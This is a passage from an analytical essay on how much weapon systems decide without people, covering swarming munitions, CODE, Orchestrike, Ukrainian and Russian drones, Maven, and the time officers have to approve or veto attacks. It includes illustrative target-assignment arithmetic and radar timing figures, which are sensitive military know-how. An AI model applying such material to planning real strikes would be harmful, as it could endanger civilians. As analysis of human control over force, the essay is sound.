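The May test also included a different arrangement, in which a ground station sent the bombs an order to engage a new high-priority target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) describes this as a link to the wider US command network. A person who sends such an order chooses the target and leaves only the task of assigning bombs to it to the software. But a network could also send the order automatically, and the bombs would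 respond the same way.

The laboratory called these weapons "semi-autonomous" because they could use only approved plays. This restricts how the weapons behave, but not necessarily what they hit. A play such as "attack the two highest-priority targets" lets the software choose which objects to attack. Weapons using some of these plays could therefore count as autonomous under the definition that the Geneva expert group's chair explained, which includes systems for which people set only the class of target.

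Golden Horde dropped twelve bombs in three tests. The laboratory did not plan to put the technology into service on this type of bomb. It also cancelled demonstrations with decoy missiles and moved the work largely into simulation, under the name Colosseum. The flights show that a small group of bombs can divide up targets on a test range, but they give little evidence of how well planners would set the priorities in a war.

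### CODE

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted one person to direct a team of uncrewed aircraft that would otherwise each need a pilot and a sensor operator. DARPA's *CODE* describes a plan in which the aircraft would constantly assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend actions for the team. A mission supervisor would approve or disapprove each recommendation. CODE stands for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, and a "denied" environment is one where the enemy blocks radio or satellite signals.

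A human can approve the aircraft's actions only while the radio link works, and CODE's engineers designed the aircraft to continue without it. At a test range in Arizona in 2018, a human commander gave the aircraft their objectives and supervised them at first. Testers then cut off communications and GPS, and the aircraft continued on the existing plan "without live human direction", according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). Up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones searched for and engaged targets, including some that appeared during the mission. The aircraft were stand-ins for armed ones, and the air defences they faced were simulated.

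So the same aircraft could need approval to attack when the connection was good and act on advance authorisation when it wasn't. If the supervisor did nothing, whether the team attacked could depend on whether the radio was working. This would make the launch decision much more serious for the commander in the ground example. An operator might expect to confirm each vehicle over a video link, but if the link failed and the munitions were set to continue, the launch order would be the last human decision.

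If the aircraft lose their link, engineers could have them continue, return to base, or keep searching but hold their fire. People choose among these responses before the flight, and the choice may affect human control more than the approval button does.

CODE held its final demonstration in February 2019 with six aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones. I-Connect007's *In the Sky and on the Ground, Collaboration Vital to DARPA's CODE* reports that the aircraft achieved their objectives even without communications or GPS. DARPA planned to pass the software to the Navy's aviation command once the programme ended that spring.

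### Orchestrike

MBDA, a European missile maker, is developing coordination software called Orchestrike for its Spear cruise missiles. Shephard Media's *MBDA shows Orchestrike swarming missile system progress at Farnborough* gives an example in which aircraft attack an air-defence site. Each missile has its own target, such as a radar, a missile battery or a hardened shelter, and each target has a priority. If the missile assigned to the top target cannot reach it, another takes over.

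The assignment formula shows what this might involve, though MBDA may calculate it differently. In this example, the radar has a value of 10, the battery 6 and the shelter 3, and each missile has a 70% chance of destroying its target. If the missile assigned to the radar is lost, the expected surviving target value rises from 5.7 to 12.7. Moving the battery's missile to the radar lowers it to 9.9, while moving the shelter's missile lowers it to 7.8. The software would therefore move the shelter's missile and leave the shelter untargeted.

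How much control people give up when weapons divide targets among themselves depends on whether the list of targets can grow after launch. MBDA told reporters in 2024 that Orchestrike would not seek out new targets and would stay within the limits of the operator's input, according to Aviation Week's *Spear 3 Missile Will Be MBDA's First Collaborative Orchestrike Weapon*. If the operator has checked every target on the list, the software can change only which of them the missiles attack and how many missiles go to each. Naval News' *MBDA Orchestrike*, which covered a 2023 demonstration, described missiles that would change their priorities if they detected new high-value targets in flight. MBDA may have narrowed the design or only described it more carefully. The difference matters a great deal legally, because nobody can have checked a target before launch if it first appeared afterward.

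MBDA has consistently promised to keep a human "in the loop", for example in the press release reprinted in ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024). An MBDA official told the defence publication Janes that a data link connects the missiles to the pilot, while the "intelligence" is on the weapons themselves. But a link alone does not establish whether the pilot must approve a change of target, can veto it or only sees it happen. Airforce Technology's *Orchestrike AI unveiled for the first time on SPEAR cruise missile* reports that the missiles can switch targets as late as about 20 seconds before impact, so any veto of such a late change would have to come very quickly.

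The same official said that Orchestrike uses deep reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a neural network by rewarding good results over many trials. This could make its decisions harder to explain. In the naval auction, an investigator can repeat the arithmetic and find that missile 3 went unopposed because its value was below 1.8. With a trained network, the investigator may find no such reason, even if people set the priorities. The network's decisions also depend on the rewards used in training, and the people who chose those rewards may never meet the pilot.

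MBDA combined a simulation with real data-link hardware for the 2024 Farnborough air show. Spear itself is still in development. In July 2026, MBDA told Janes that it hoped to have the missile certified for integration on British F-35Bs by the end of the year, so that full testing could begin. The company also agreed that month to put Spear on two uncrewed aircraft, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and MBDA Commit To Weapons Collaboration* (2026). If those missiles carried Orchestrike, the person supervising them would depend on two links, one to the aircraft and one from the aircraft to the missiles.

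### Three ways a group reaches a decision

Burak Oktenli's Lieber Institute article describes three arrangements, each putting the human choice in a different place. One uses separate thresholds, another uses a lead drone, and in the third, the success of the group as a whole is what counts.

When each drone has its own threshold, one drone that does not meet its threshold can hold back the whole group. Oktenli gives the example of small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war, and considers responsibility for their attacks fairly easy to trace because people explicitly confirmed them. That reason does not apply if each drone's threshold is a number in its software, such as 90% confidence that an object is an air-defence vehicle, because nobody confirms anything during the flight. The human choices are then setting the number and deciding to launch with it.

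A group of drones can also succeed as a whole if enough of them reach their targets, and planners accept in advance that many will fail. People choose how many drones to send and how many hits count as success. Oktenli argues that responsibility here spreads across the whole group, because no single drone's conduct can show whether the operation was lawful.

In the ground example, suppose that each of the twelve munitions independently has a 60% chance of destroying an air-defence vehicle, and that the commander needs at least four hits. The chance of success is over 98%, but on average almost five munitions will fail. The measure of success does not include where the failed munitions land, so a mission that destroyed four vehicles and a bus would still meet its goal.

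Auctions raise a similar difficulty even though they give each weapon a definite target. Nobody can explain ship C's shot at missile 2 from C's data alone, because the shot depended on the bids from A and B and on the value of missile 3. An investigator would need the bids from all three ships, in order.

Oktenli notes that analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes as groups that follow a leader. In such a group, whoever set the leader's parameters made the human choice, and Oktenli asks whether that person understood what the followers would do once committed. A commander might, for example, check carefully which vehicles the lead munition may attack without considering how many of the other eleven munitions would follow it to the same vehicle.

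## How much present systems decide without a person

A weapon's autonomy varies from task to task, so the single label that armed forces and manufacturers often give it, such as "semi-autonomous" or "fully autonomous", is not very informative.

It is more useful to ask who performs each of the five parts of the engagement decision. In the table, "documented" means independent analysts have published evidence for the answer, or official accounts have agreed on it for years. "Claimed" means the answer depends on statements by a manufacturer or a state, including Ukraine's statements about Russian drones. "Unknown" means there is no good public evidence.

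| System | Identifies the target | Authorises the attack | Allots the weapon | Fires, or makes the final dive | Can call it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship and land air defence in automatic mode | Software (documented) | Crew, in advance (documented) | Software (documented) | Software (documented) | Crew, if there is time (documented) |
| Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone | Software (claimed) | People, in advance (claimed) | Unknown | Software (claimed) | Unknown |
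| Drones that lock on near the target (Ukraine, Russia) | Operator (documented) | Operator (documented) | Operator (documented) | Software (documented) | Nobody, once the link fails (documented) |
| Swarmer's coordinating software (Ukraine) | Operator (claimed) | Operator (claimed) | Software (claimed) | Software (claimed) | Unknown; accounts conflict |
| "Terminator mode" test (Ukraine) | Software (claimed) | People, at launch (claimed) | Unknown | Software (claimed) | Nobody (claimed) |
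| V2U attack drone, late 2025 version (Russia) | Software (claimed) | People, at launch (claimed) | Unknown | Software (claimed) | Nobody (claimed) |
| Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 (Russia) | A person picks the site, software the object (claimed) | People, at launch (claimed) | Unknown | Software (claimed) | Nobody (claimed) |
| Atlas drone swarm (China) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
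| Nemyx swarm software (United States) | Operator (claimed) | Operator (claimed) | Unknown | Software (claimed) | Unknown |
| Replicator's teaming software (United States) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft (United States) | Unknown | A person (claimed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Maven Smart System, at headquarters (United States) | Software proposes (claimed) | A person (claimed) | Software proposes (claimed) | A separate unit (claimed) | Depends on the weapon |

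In every row that has an answer, a person authorises the attack at some point, but in five rows that happens before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will hit. Only two rows rest on documented evidence, and one of those describes decades-old technology.

### Air defence in automatic mode

Some of the oldest systems leave the fewest decisions to people. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can search for, track and fire at targets by itself, according to the US Navy. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, follows rules that the crew loads about features such as a tracked object's speed, height and course. In its most permissive mode, it launches interceptors at any object that fits the rules unless someone intervenes. The land-based Patriot battery has a similar automatic mode. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz counted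 about 30 countries with defences of this general kind.

The crew chooses the mode, so the same ship can switch within a day from requiring approval for every launch to giving its officers only a veto. A "level of autonomy" for Aegis would therefore describe the mode it is set to. The captain's decision to switch modes may matter more than anything the officers do once the missiles appear.

Ukraine has extended this approach to cheap drones. According to The Cipher Brief's opinion essay *Human vs. Machine*, the Octopus interceptor destroys incoming Russian drones under preset rules, without a person approving each interception. The essay argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths, including civilian deaths, than letting the system fire. This argument is strong in Ukraine, which closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022, so a mistaken interception would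 probably destroy one of its own drones. The argument is weaker in the naval example, because an airliner might be in the same airspace as the missiles.

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose a gun system called Bullfrog for use against drones. JURIST cites it as an example of fielded hardware that can select and engage targets by itself, but the functions the article lists are detecting, tracking and automatic aiming. A gun that aims itself but waits for a marine to fire leaves the marine to approve the shot, and it could look identical from outside to one that fires without approval.

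### Lock-on after an operator has chosen

AI on attack drones mostly handles the last stretch of the flight. An operator picks a target on video, and software then steers the drone into the target, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that this had been the only large-scale use of machine vision by either side in Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian drones recognise targets in combat from about 1 kilometre away on average, up from 300 metres, and from 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

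The Molniya, a cheap Russian drone of foam and plywood that volunteers first built in garages, can use very simple guidance software. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognising it as a tank or a lorry. This is enough if the operator has chosen the target well and nothing gets in the way. But if two vehicles pass close together, software of this kind could start following the wrong one and would have little means of detecting the mistake. All the mass-produced versions have some guidance of this kind, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025.

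Outsiders can easily overestimate what the software did in a particular attack. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero reported that its Lancet loitering munitions had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which might suggest that AI had steered the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. But a Lancet operator described switching on a feature called "Ira" that takes over near the target. Both accounts may be true, since operators can choose whether to use the feature.

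It is similarly unclear whether the drones in Operation Spider's Web acted without an operator. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, the drones recognised bombers for themselves when the signal failed, and dived once the camera image matched their training, but Kateryna Bondar of CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone had done this.

### Groups that share out an attack

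The best-known coordinating software in combat comes from Swarmer, a company with Ukrainian founders. Typically, a reconnaissance drone charts the route, and the drones carrying bombs then decide among themselves which will strike and when. They can also adjust if a battery runs low (Cherevko, 2025, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, citing a Wall Street Journal report).

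Most of these groups are small. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, drawing on the same report, cites a Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times in a year. Most missions involved three drones, some as many as eight, and tests had reached 25. Serhii Kupriienko, who founded Swarmer, says the software cuts the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. He also told Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* (2025) that units had carried out more than 70,000 operations with it. SAN mentions more than 10,000 missions, though the two figures may count different things.

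Swarmer says a person chooses the target. Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm* reports that a human still makes the final decision to strike. SAN quotes Kupriienko: "You set the target and the drones do the rest", but *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* attributes almost the same words to the officer. Who said it matters because someone who has used the software in combat is a better witness than the head of the company that sells it.

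How much the drones decide also depends on what "target" means. If the operator marks one gun, the drones decide only which of them will hit it, but if the operator marks a trench, the drones may also be choosing among the people in it. Kupriienko told Defense One that drones in a group can exchange targets, match their payloads to them and carry out target discovery. Target discovery would mean that software does part of the identification, although Kupriienko did not say whether a person then has to confirm what the drones find.

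It is also unclear how well anyone can stop such an attack. Defense One describes the pilots as hands-off supervisors. According to an account of Swarmer's approach in Ukraine's Arms Monitor, an operator can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". If that is right, the operator approves the attack but has very little control once it begins.

Nemyx, an American swarm software product made by Auterion, divides decisions between operator and drones in a similar way. In an Auterion demonstration in Florida, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets with live warheads. Auterion calls this the first live-fire demonstration of its kind by a company using small, expendable drones. In a military exercise, according to Auterion, an operator marked four light vehicles on a screen, and the drones flew to them and carried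 out simulated attacks "without further operator input". Rozouvan reports in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm* that the largest group so far had at least 20 drones, and that the company's chief executive says the design can support hundreds.

*Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) describes a British test in Wales in which software picked the targets and a person then gave only the go-ahead to strike. Two of the eight quadcopters scouted ahead while the others tracked what they found. A person gave approval in both this test and the American exercise, but the American operator had to find the vehicles on the screen and could hardly avoid looking at them, while the British operator could have approved the software's choices without looking closely.

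### Ukraine's "Terminator mode" test

Ukraine may have let drones choose their targets entirely on their own at least once. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test from about two years earlier near the town of Chasiv Yar. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports that quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres to a set section of the front, then searched for targets and attacked them with no video or other link to an operator. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Kokhanovskyy. Operators using piloted drones later found that the targets hit included "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

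The test closely resembles the ground example, but the commander in that example permits attacks only on air-defence vehicles, while the quadcopters were apparently free to attack anything they found. Reports also call the ten quadcopters a swarm, but if they had no radio contact with one another either, they could not have divided up the targets, and several could have dived at the same truck.

The evidence for the test is thin. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), notes that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test. The piloted drones showed bodies and a wrecked truck, but on a heavily contested front line it is hard to tell from the air what killed someone. A drone maker also has a commercial reason to tell such a story. Still, the story is awkward for Ukraine, so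 a Ukrainian executive is somewhat less likely to have invented it. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* notes that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack.

Kokhanovskyy said that nobody had used the mode more widely. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The battery would give people more control over shooting down drones than the test gave them over killing soldiers.

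Officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated, however, that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Meduza, no deaths from those attacks had been reported as of August 2026.

### Russian drones without a radio link

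Russia's V2U is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a usual range of 40 to 60 kilometres. V2Us that Ukraine brought down in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those brought down in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, according to CSIS. Nobody could have approved, vetoed or recalled an attack by these later drones after launch.

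The V2U carries a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for running AI, which reportedly runs a neural network that finds vehicles, infrastructure and human activity in camera images. This is better evidence that the drone chose its own targets than the missing modem is. A drone without a modem could be flying to fixed coordinates, as a cruise missile does without an operator. CSIS says the network recognises objects by contrast, shape and motion. If so, the drone might be able to find a lorry without being able to tell whether it is military.

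CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled it and then made coordinated attacks. CSIS takes this as a sign that the group chose its own target. But Ukraine recovered V2Us with modems a month later, so an operator may have redirected the group. The attack would be much better evidence of autonomous target choice if it had happened in November.

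There is also little evidence about how the V2Us coordinate. Six or seven fly in formation, and if air defences hit one, the others take evasive action and regroup. Distinctive wing markings might let them recognise one another by camera, without radio, although CSIS acknowledges that this is an inference. This behaviour shows that they coordinate their movement, but they could do that without any procedure for dividing up targets, and nobody has shown that they have one.

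Manufacturers' claims would be an even poorer guide. Since 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted a large drone that would manage up to ten smaller ones and reassign their tasks in flight. CSIS found no verifiable evidence that such a swarm had reached the battlefield, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm it either. Because Russia readily tries out half-finished systems in combat, this lack of evidence is a fairly good reason to doubt the company's claims.

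#### The deaths at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. CSIS had already linked the V2U, another Russian drone, to civilian casualties, so these deaths may not have been the first.

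Ukrainian investigators told the New York Times they thought nobody was flying the drone, partly because it was one of about six flying together and none was transmitting. Similar drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and each contained a Jetson Orin computer. The investigators read the unencrypted images and code on the computers. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software would look for something it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank, and steer into it.

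Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Bondar called the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI. Nvidia replied that the chips have many uses. The drones could use them to navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images. The missing antennas rule out a pilot, but not a fixed aim point. Only the code is direct evidence of whether the software picked its own target, and the public has only Ukraine's description of the code.

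It is also unclear how much of this evidence comes from the drone that killed people. Meduza reports that investigators read the computer from the drone that struck the city, while Tu.no reports that they analysed drones that had not exploded. The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones. Mako warns that drones without a data link may leave investigators few traces, such as operator logs or video. The failed drones at Zaporizhzhia carried useful records of their own, but Russia could encrypt such records in future to stop investigators from reading them.

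Even if Ukraine is right about the code, the software's choice of target may not have caused the three deaths. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded there. If so, the deaths resulted from bad flying. A person had also chosen the petrol station, leaving the software to choose what to hit there. Calling the drone "fully autonomous" depends on treating the propane tank as the target, but the station could equally be called the target and the tank only an aim point.

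### China and the United States

Reports on China's Atlas system describe one operator controlling 96 drones. One person cannot fly 96 aircraft, so software must handle most of their movement, but the number does not show who chooses the targets. The operator might mark 96 objects one by one, approve a list that the software has drawn up, or permit attacks on a whole class of vehicles. China is not known to have used Atlas in a war, so opponents have no wreckage to examine, whereas Ukraine was able to examine wreckage of the V2U.

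The Pentagon began its Replicator programme in 2023 to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. In 2024 it chose several companies to write "collaborative teaming" software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of them. It has since moved the work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. These programmes aim to automate movement and the division of tasks, but there is much less public detail about what an operator sees before an attack or what the drones do if they lose contact.

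The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Mako describes the programme as building legal and operational limits into the aircraft from the start, so that software can do more of the sensing and coordination while people keep the final decision to use force. The aircraft are still in development, so this is a statement of intent. The approach would allow a pilot either to examine each target or to approve a whole group with a single command.

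### Software that sets the menu at headquarters

Some targeting software has no weapon of its own. It combines reports from many sensors, marks likely targets and suggests which unit should attack each one. An officer then gives the order. The main American example is Maven Smart System, which Palantir built. In March 2026 it became the official backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect all the services' sensors and weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), a summary of a policy brief by Bondar and Matt Mande.

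JURIST reports that Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, has called Maven "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran, but Palantir sells Maven. To judge how much Maven shaped the attacks, an outsider would need to know how many began with one of its suggestions and how often officers rejected one.

Bondar and Mande argue that US policy is wrong to define an autonomous weapon by what the munition does. In their view, the software that assigns targets and times attacks across hundreds of platforms is already selecting and engaging targets. They are largely right about selecting, but their argument about engaging goes too far as long as an officer has to order each attack. If the officer does nothing, no suggestion from Maven leads to a shot, whereas an Aegis ship in automatic mode would fire. Their argument becomes much stronger if officers approve long lists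 of targets at once, or if the network passes orders to weapons automatically.

Software can also influence an officer who remains free to refuse. In the ground example, suppose a program at headquarters finds an air-defence vehicle and offers the commander a loitering munition in two minutes, artillery in four or an aircraft in fifteen. If nobody set up the program to suggest waiting until the road is clear, the commander has to think of that unprompted. The order of the options also influences the choice, and it may depend on values that someone else entered weeks earlier.

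If the software wrongly lists a civilian lorry, the officer can reject it and may be the last person able to prevent an unlawful attack. If the software leaves out a real air-defence vehicle, the officer cannot restore it because it never appears on the screen, so the vehicle survives and may shoot down an aircraft.

The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in images from drones and other cameras, or about 70 an hour around the clock. People still validate the targets and decide which ones are worth a munition, and Ukrainian officials emphasise that the software filters targets without replacing human judgment. But filtering is a large part of identification, and analysts who depend on the software to search that much video will rarely see what it passed over.

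Planning software can affect an attack even earlier. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* describes the Pentagon's Thunderforge project, which is meant to help military planners make plans and decisions with AI. Days before an officer sees any particular target, such a plan could determine where drones will search and which weapons will be nearby.

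## How many seconds a person has to decide

An officer can approve or veto an attack only if there is time. In the naval example, the officer has at most the missile's flight time, and a rough calculation shows how much of that is left for the decision.

### The time budget at sea

The figures here are round numbers for illustration and do not describe any particular ship or missile. A low missile comes over the horizon, into view of the ship's radar, at about this distance:

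distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with both heights in metres

A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship 41 seconds later.

The machines use up some of those seconds. Suppose the software takes 6 seconds to form a track, and the last useful interceptor has to meet the missile 3 kilometres out. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, and the missile would cover the final 3 kilometres in a little over 4. Subtracting all three times from the total gives the time the officer has to decide.

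| | Ship's radar alone | With the aircraft's track |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at first detection | 27.6 km | 150 km |
| Time until impact | 40.6 s | 220.6 s |
| Forming a track | 6 s | 6 s |
| Last interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Missile's final 3 km | 4.4 s | 4.4 s |
| Left for the decision | about 25 s | about 205 s |
| For each of eight missiles, judged one by one | about 3 s | about 26 s |

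The 25 seconds run until the last possible shot, so an officer who uses them all has no time for a second attempt if the interceptor misses. If the missile flew twice as fast, the officer's time would fall by more than half, to about 7 seconds, because the flight would take half as long but the software and the interceptor would need as many seconds as before. With eight missiles, the officer would have less than one second for each.

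The surveillance aircraft can give the officers more than three minutes to decide if it shares its track when the missile is 150 kilometres away. It needs to be only about 1,200 metres up to have a clear line to the missile at that distance. The officers could radio the aircraft's crew to ask what the track is based on, or try to contact the object in case it is a civilian aircraft. If the interceptors need a radar beam from the ship, the ships still cannot hit the missile until it comes over the horizon, but the officers can do most of their checking before then. They can also treat the early decision as provisional and review it when the ship's own radar picks up the missile.

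Coordination can therefore give people more time to decide, but an attacker can also use it to leave them less. Eight missiles arriving a minute apart would leave the officer 25 seconds for each one, even without the aircraft. The officer has only 3 seconds for each because the attacker timed them to arrive together.

A captain might also use the extra minutes for something other than human judgment, such as firing more interceptors, or might leave the ships in automatic mode anyway. The extra time also depends on the aircraft, so if the enemy shoots it down or jams its link, a crew that has trained with three minutes to decide suddenly has 25 seconds.

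### Pressure without a deadline

In the ground example, no one has to decide within seconds, because a munition that has found a vehicle can keep circling while an operator looks at the picture. The vehicle may hide or open fire in the meantime, but waiting is rarely as risky as it is with an incoming missile.

The time an operator has for each decision depends partly on how many objects the munitions report. If the twelve munitions report 12 vehicles during their 40 minutes, a single operator has 200 seconds for each. If they report 240 objects that might be air-defence vehicles, the operator has 10 seconds. The number of reports depends on the software's confidence threshold for reporting an object, which someone set before launch. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer real vehicles, but the operator has less time to catch false reports.

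An operator who loses the radio link to a weapon may have no time to decide. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), a US advocacy group, calls lost links the strongest military argument for autonomy, since a drone that needs permission to attack is useless once jamming cuts it off. ARI adds that the risk of an unintended attack is highest then, because nobody can recall the weapon. However, preset rules could make a munition with half an hour of fuel wait to attack until the link returns.

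The third source of pressure is competition. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, has called for the military to adopt AI at "wartime speed". China's state-owned electronics group CETC says the country is moving from small demonstrations of drone swarms to large-scale use, as Liang reported in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026). CETC also warned that an impressive display does not prove a swarm can fight. In Ukraine, pressure also comes from a shortage of people. The Cipher Brief reports that front-line units have 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and that one brigade said it lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. These shortages give commanders good reason to want each remaining operator to handle more drones.

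Shortening review may speed up an attack only slightly, so competition is a weaker reason to do it than it first appears. If a munition takes 15 minutes to find a vehicle, cutting the operator's review from 30 seconds to 5 makes the attack less than 3% faster. Paul Scharre, whom ARI quotes, similarly argues that for many uses a person could still authorise each target without much delay, because nobody has to steer the weapon. Review slows an attack much more when one person has a queue of targets.

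### When targets arrive faster than anyone can review them

At its fastest, Ukraine's Avengers software finds a possible target about every 50 seconds. Many people presumably share that work. But suppose that one analyst receives a possible target every 50 seconds on average, at irregular intervals. In a standard model of a queue, the average wait before review is:

wait = review time × b ÷ (1 − b)

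Here b is the share of the time that the analyst is busy, which is the review time divided by 50 seconds.

| Average time to review one target | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 60% | 45 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 90% | almost 7 minutes |
| 60 seconds | More than 100% | Grows for as long as targets keep coming |

Spending 15 more seconds on each target makes the wait for review nine times as long. At 60 seconds per target, the analyst falls behind by 12 targets an hour and ends an eight-hour shift with almost 100 still waiting. By then, many of those vehicles will have moved, so even a careful review would rely on outdated information.

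A commander can deal with the backlog by adding analysts or dropping some targets, but it is often easier to review each target faster, and eventually to approve whole lists at once. With *batch approval*, a person still agrees before anything is fired, but makes one decision about many targets. Suppose software is right about each target 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A list of 20 targets then has only a 36% chance of containing no mistake. An officer who checks three entries and approves the list has approved the other 17 without reviewing them.

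Batch approval is sometimes reasonable. Eight objects that fly side by side at 680 metres per second, 5 metres above the sea, are almost certainly all missiles, and an officer loses little by judging them together. The danger is that the software may have added a ninth track to the group by mistake. On land, 20 vehicles in different places have much less in common, because one may be next to a school and another in an empty field.

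The Cipher Brief's essay suggests merging duplicate alerts and limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given period. It also proposes treating an approval rate close to 100% under heavy load as a warning that people are rubber-stamping. Both proposals are sensible, but a cap keeps some real targets off the screen, which makes the software's ranking more important, and a high approval rate could also mean that the software is usually right. To check, a unit could have other analysts review a sample of the same targets with plenty of time, then count how often they disagree with the original decisions.

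### One person and a hundred robots

American civil rules forbid one person to pilot more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, as *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes operations, notes. DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested whether one person could supervise a hundred robots at once. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answered "Yes!" based on the programme's last field exercise, at an army training site at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

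The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the site. The robots were small drones and ground vehicles, some real and some simulated. The commander chose a task, such as surveying a building, and software usually picked the robots and planned their routes. Adams told Oregon State University that one person could not have driven that many vehicles individually.

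Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. Every five seconds, an algorithm used these data to estimate the commander's workload, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, four of them with simulated robots only, 377 of 12,181 estimates (about 3%) met that threshold. The longest period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

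Some periods were much harder than the average. On a day when visitors came to watch, the commander launched as many robots as possible at the start, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The commander sent out 103 different robots during that shift, including simulated ones. The longest overload came the following day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander struggled to get commands through. Overload therefore tended to come when something had gone wrong, which in a battle may also be when a person most needs to look carefully at a target.

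The 3% figure is also uncertain. Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped to develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from an average in a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. That average could easily be too low for someone watching a hundred robots. But stress probably raised the estimates of physical effort, so the overall error could be in either direction.

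The study's most important limitation for decisions to use force is that the commanders hardly had to identify anything. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and software looked up what each tag meant. Real cameras make mistakes, which Adams and colleagues acknowledge might increase the workload. Live video might help a commander check a target, but the team found it of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact. The study is therefore very weak evidence that one person can judge a hundred targets, although it is good evidence that one person can send a hundred robots to do useful things.

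One commander also said "We were flying blind" about a period when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date. In that time, the bus in the ground example would travel about 500 metres at 60 kilometres an hour. An operator relying on such an old picture might approve an attack on a vehicle that seemed to be alone, when the bus was by then close to it.

Newer programmes have the same aim. In November 2026, the Pentagon announced progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. An officer quoted in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) said it would reduce operators' workload. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system that lets one operator control a group of drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies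 Drone Swarming System In Trials*. These statements come from the developers, and a lower workload per drone may not help the operator much if commanders respond by adding drones.

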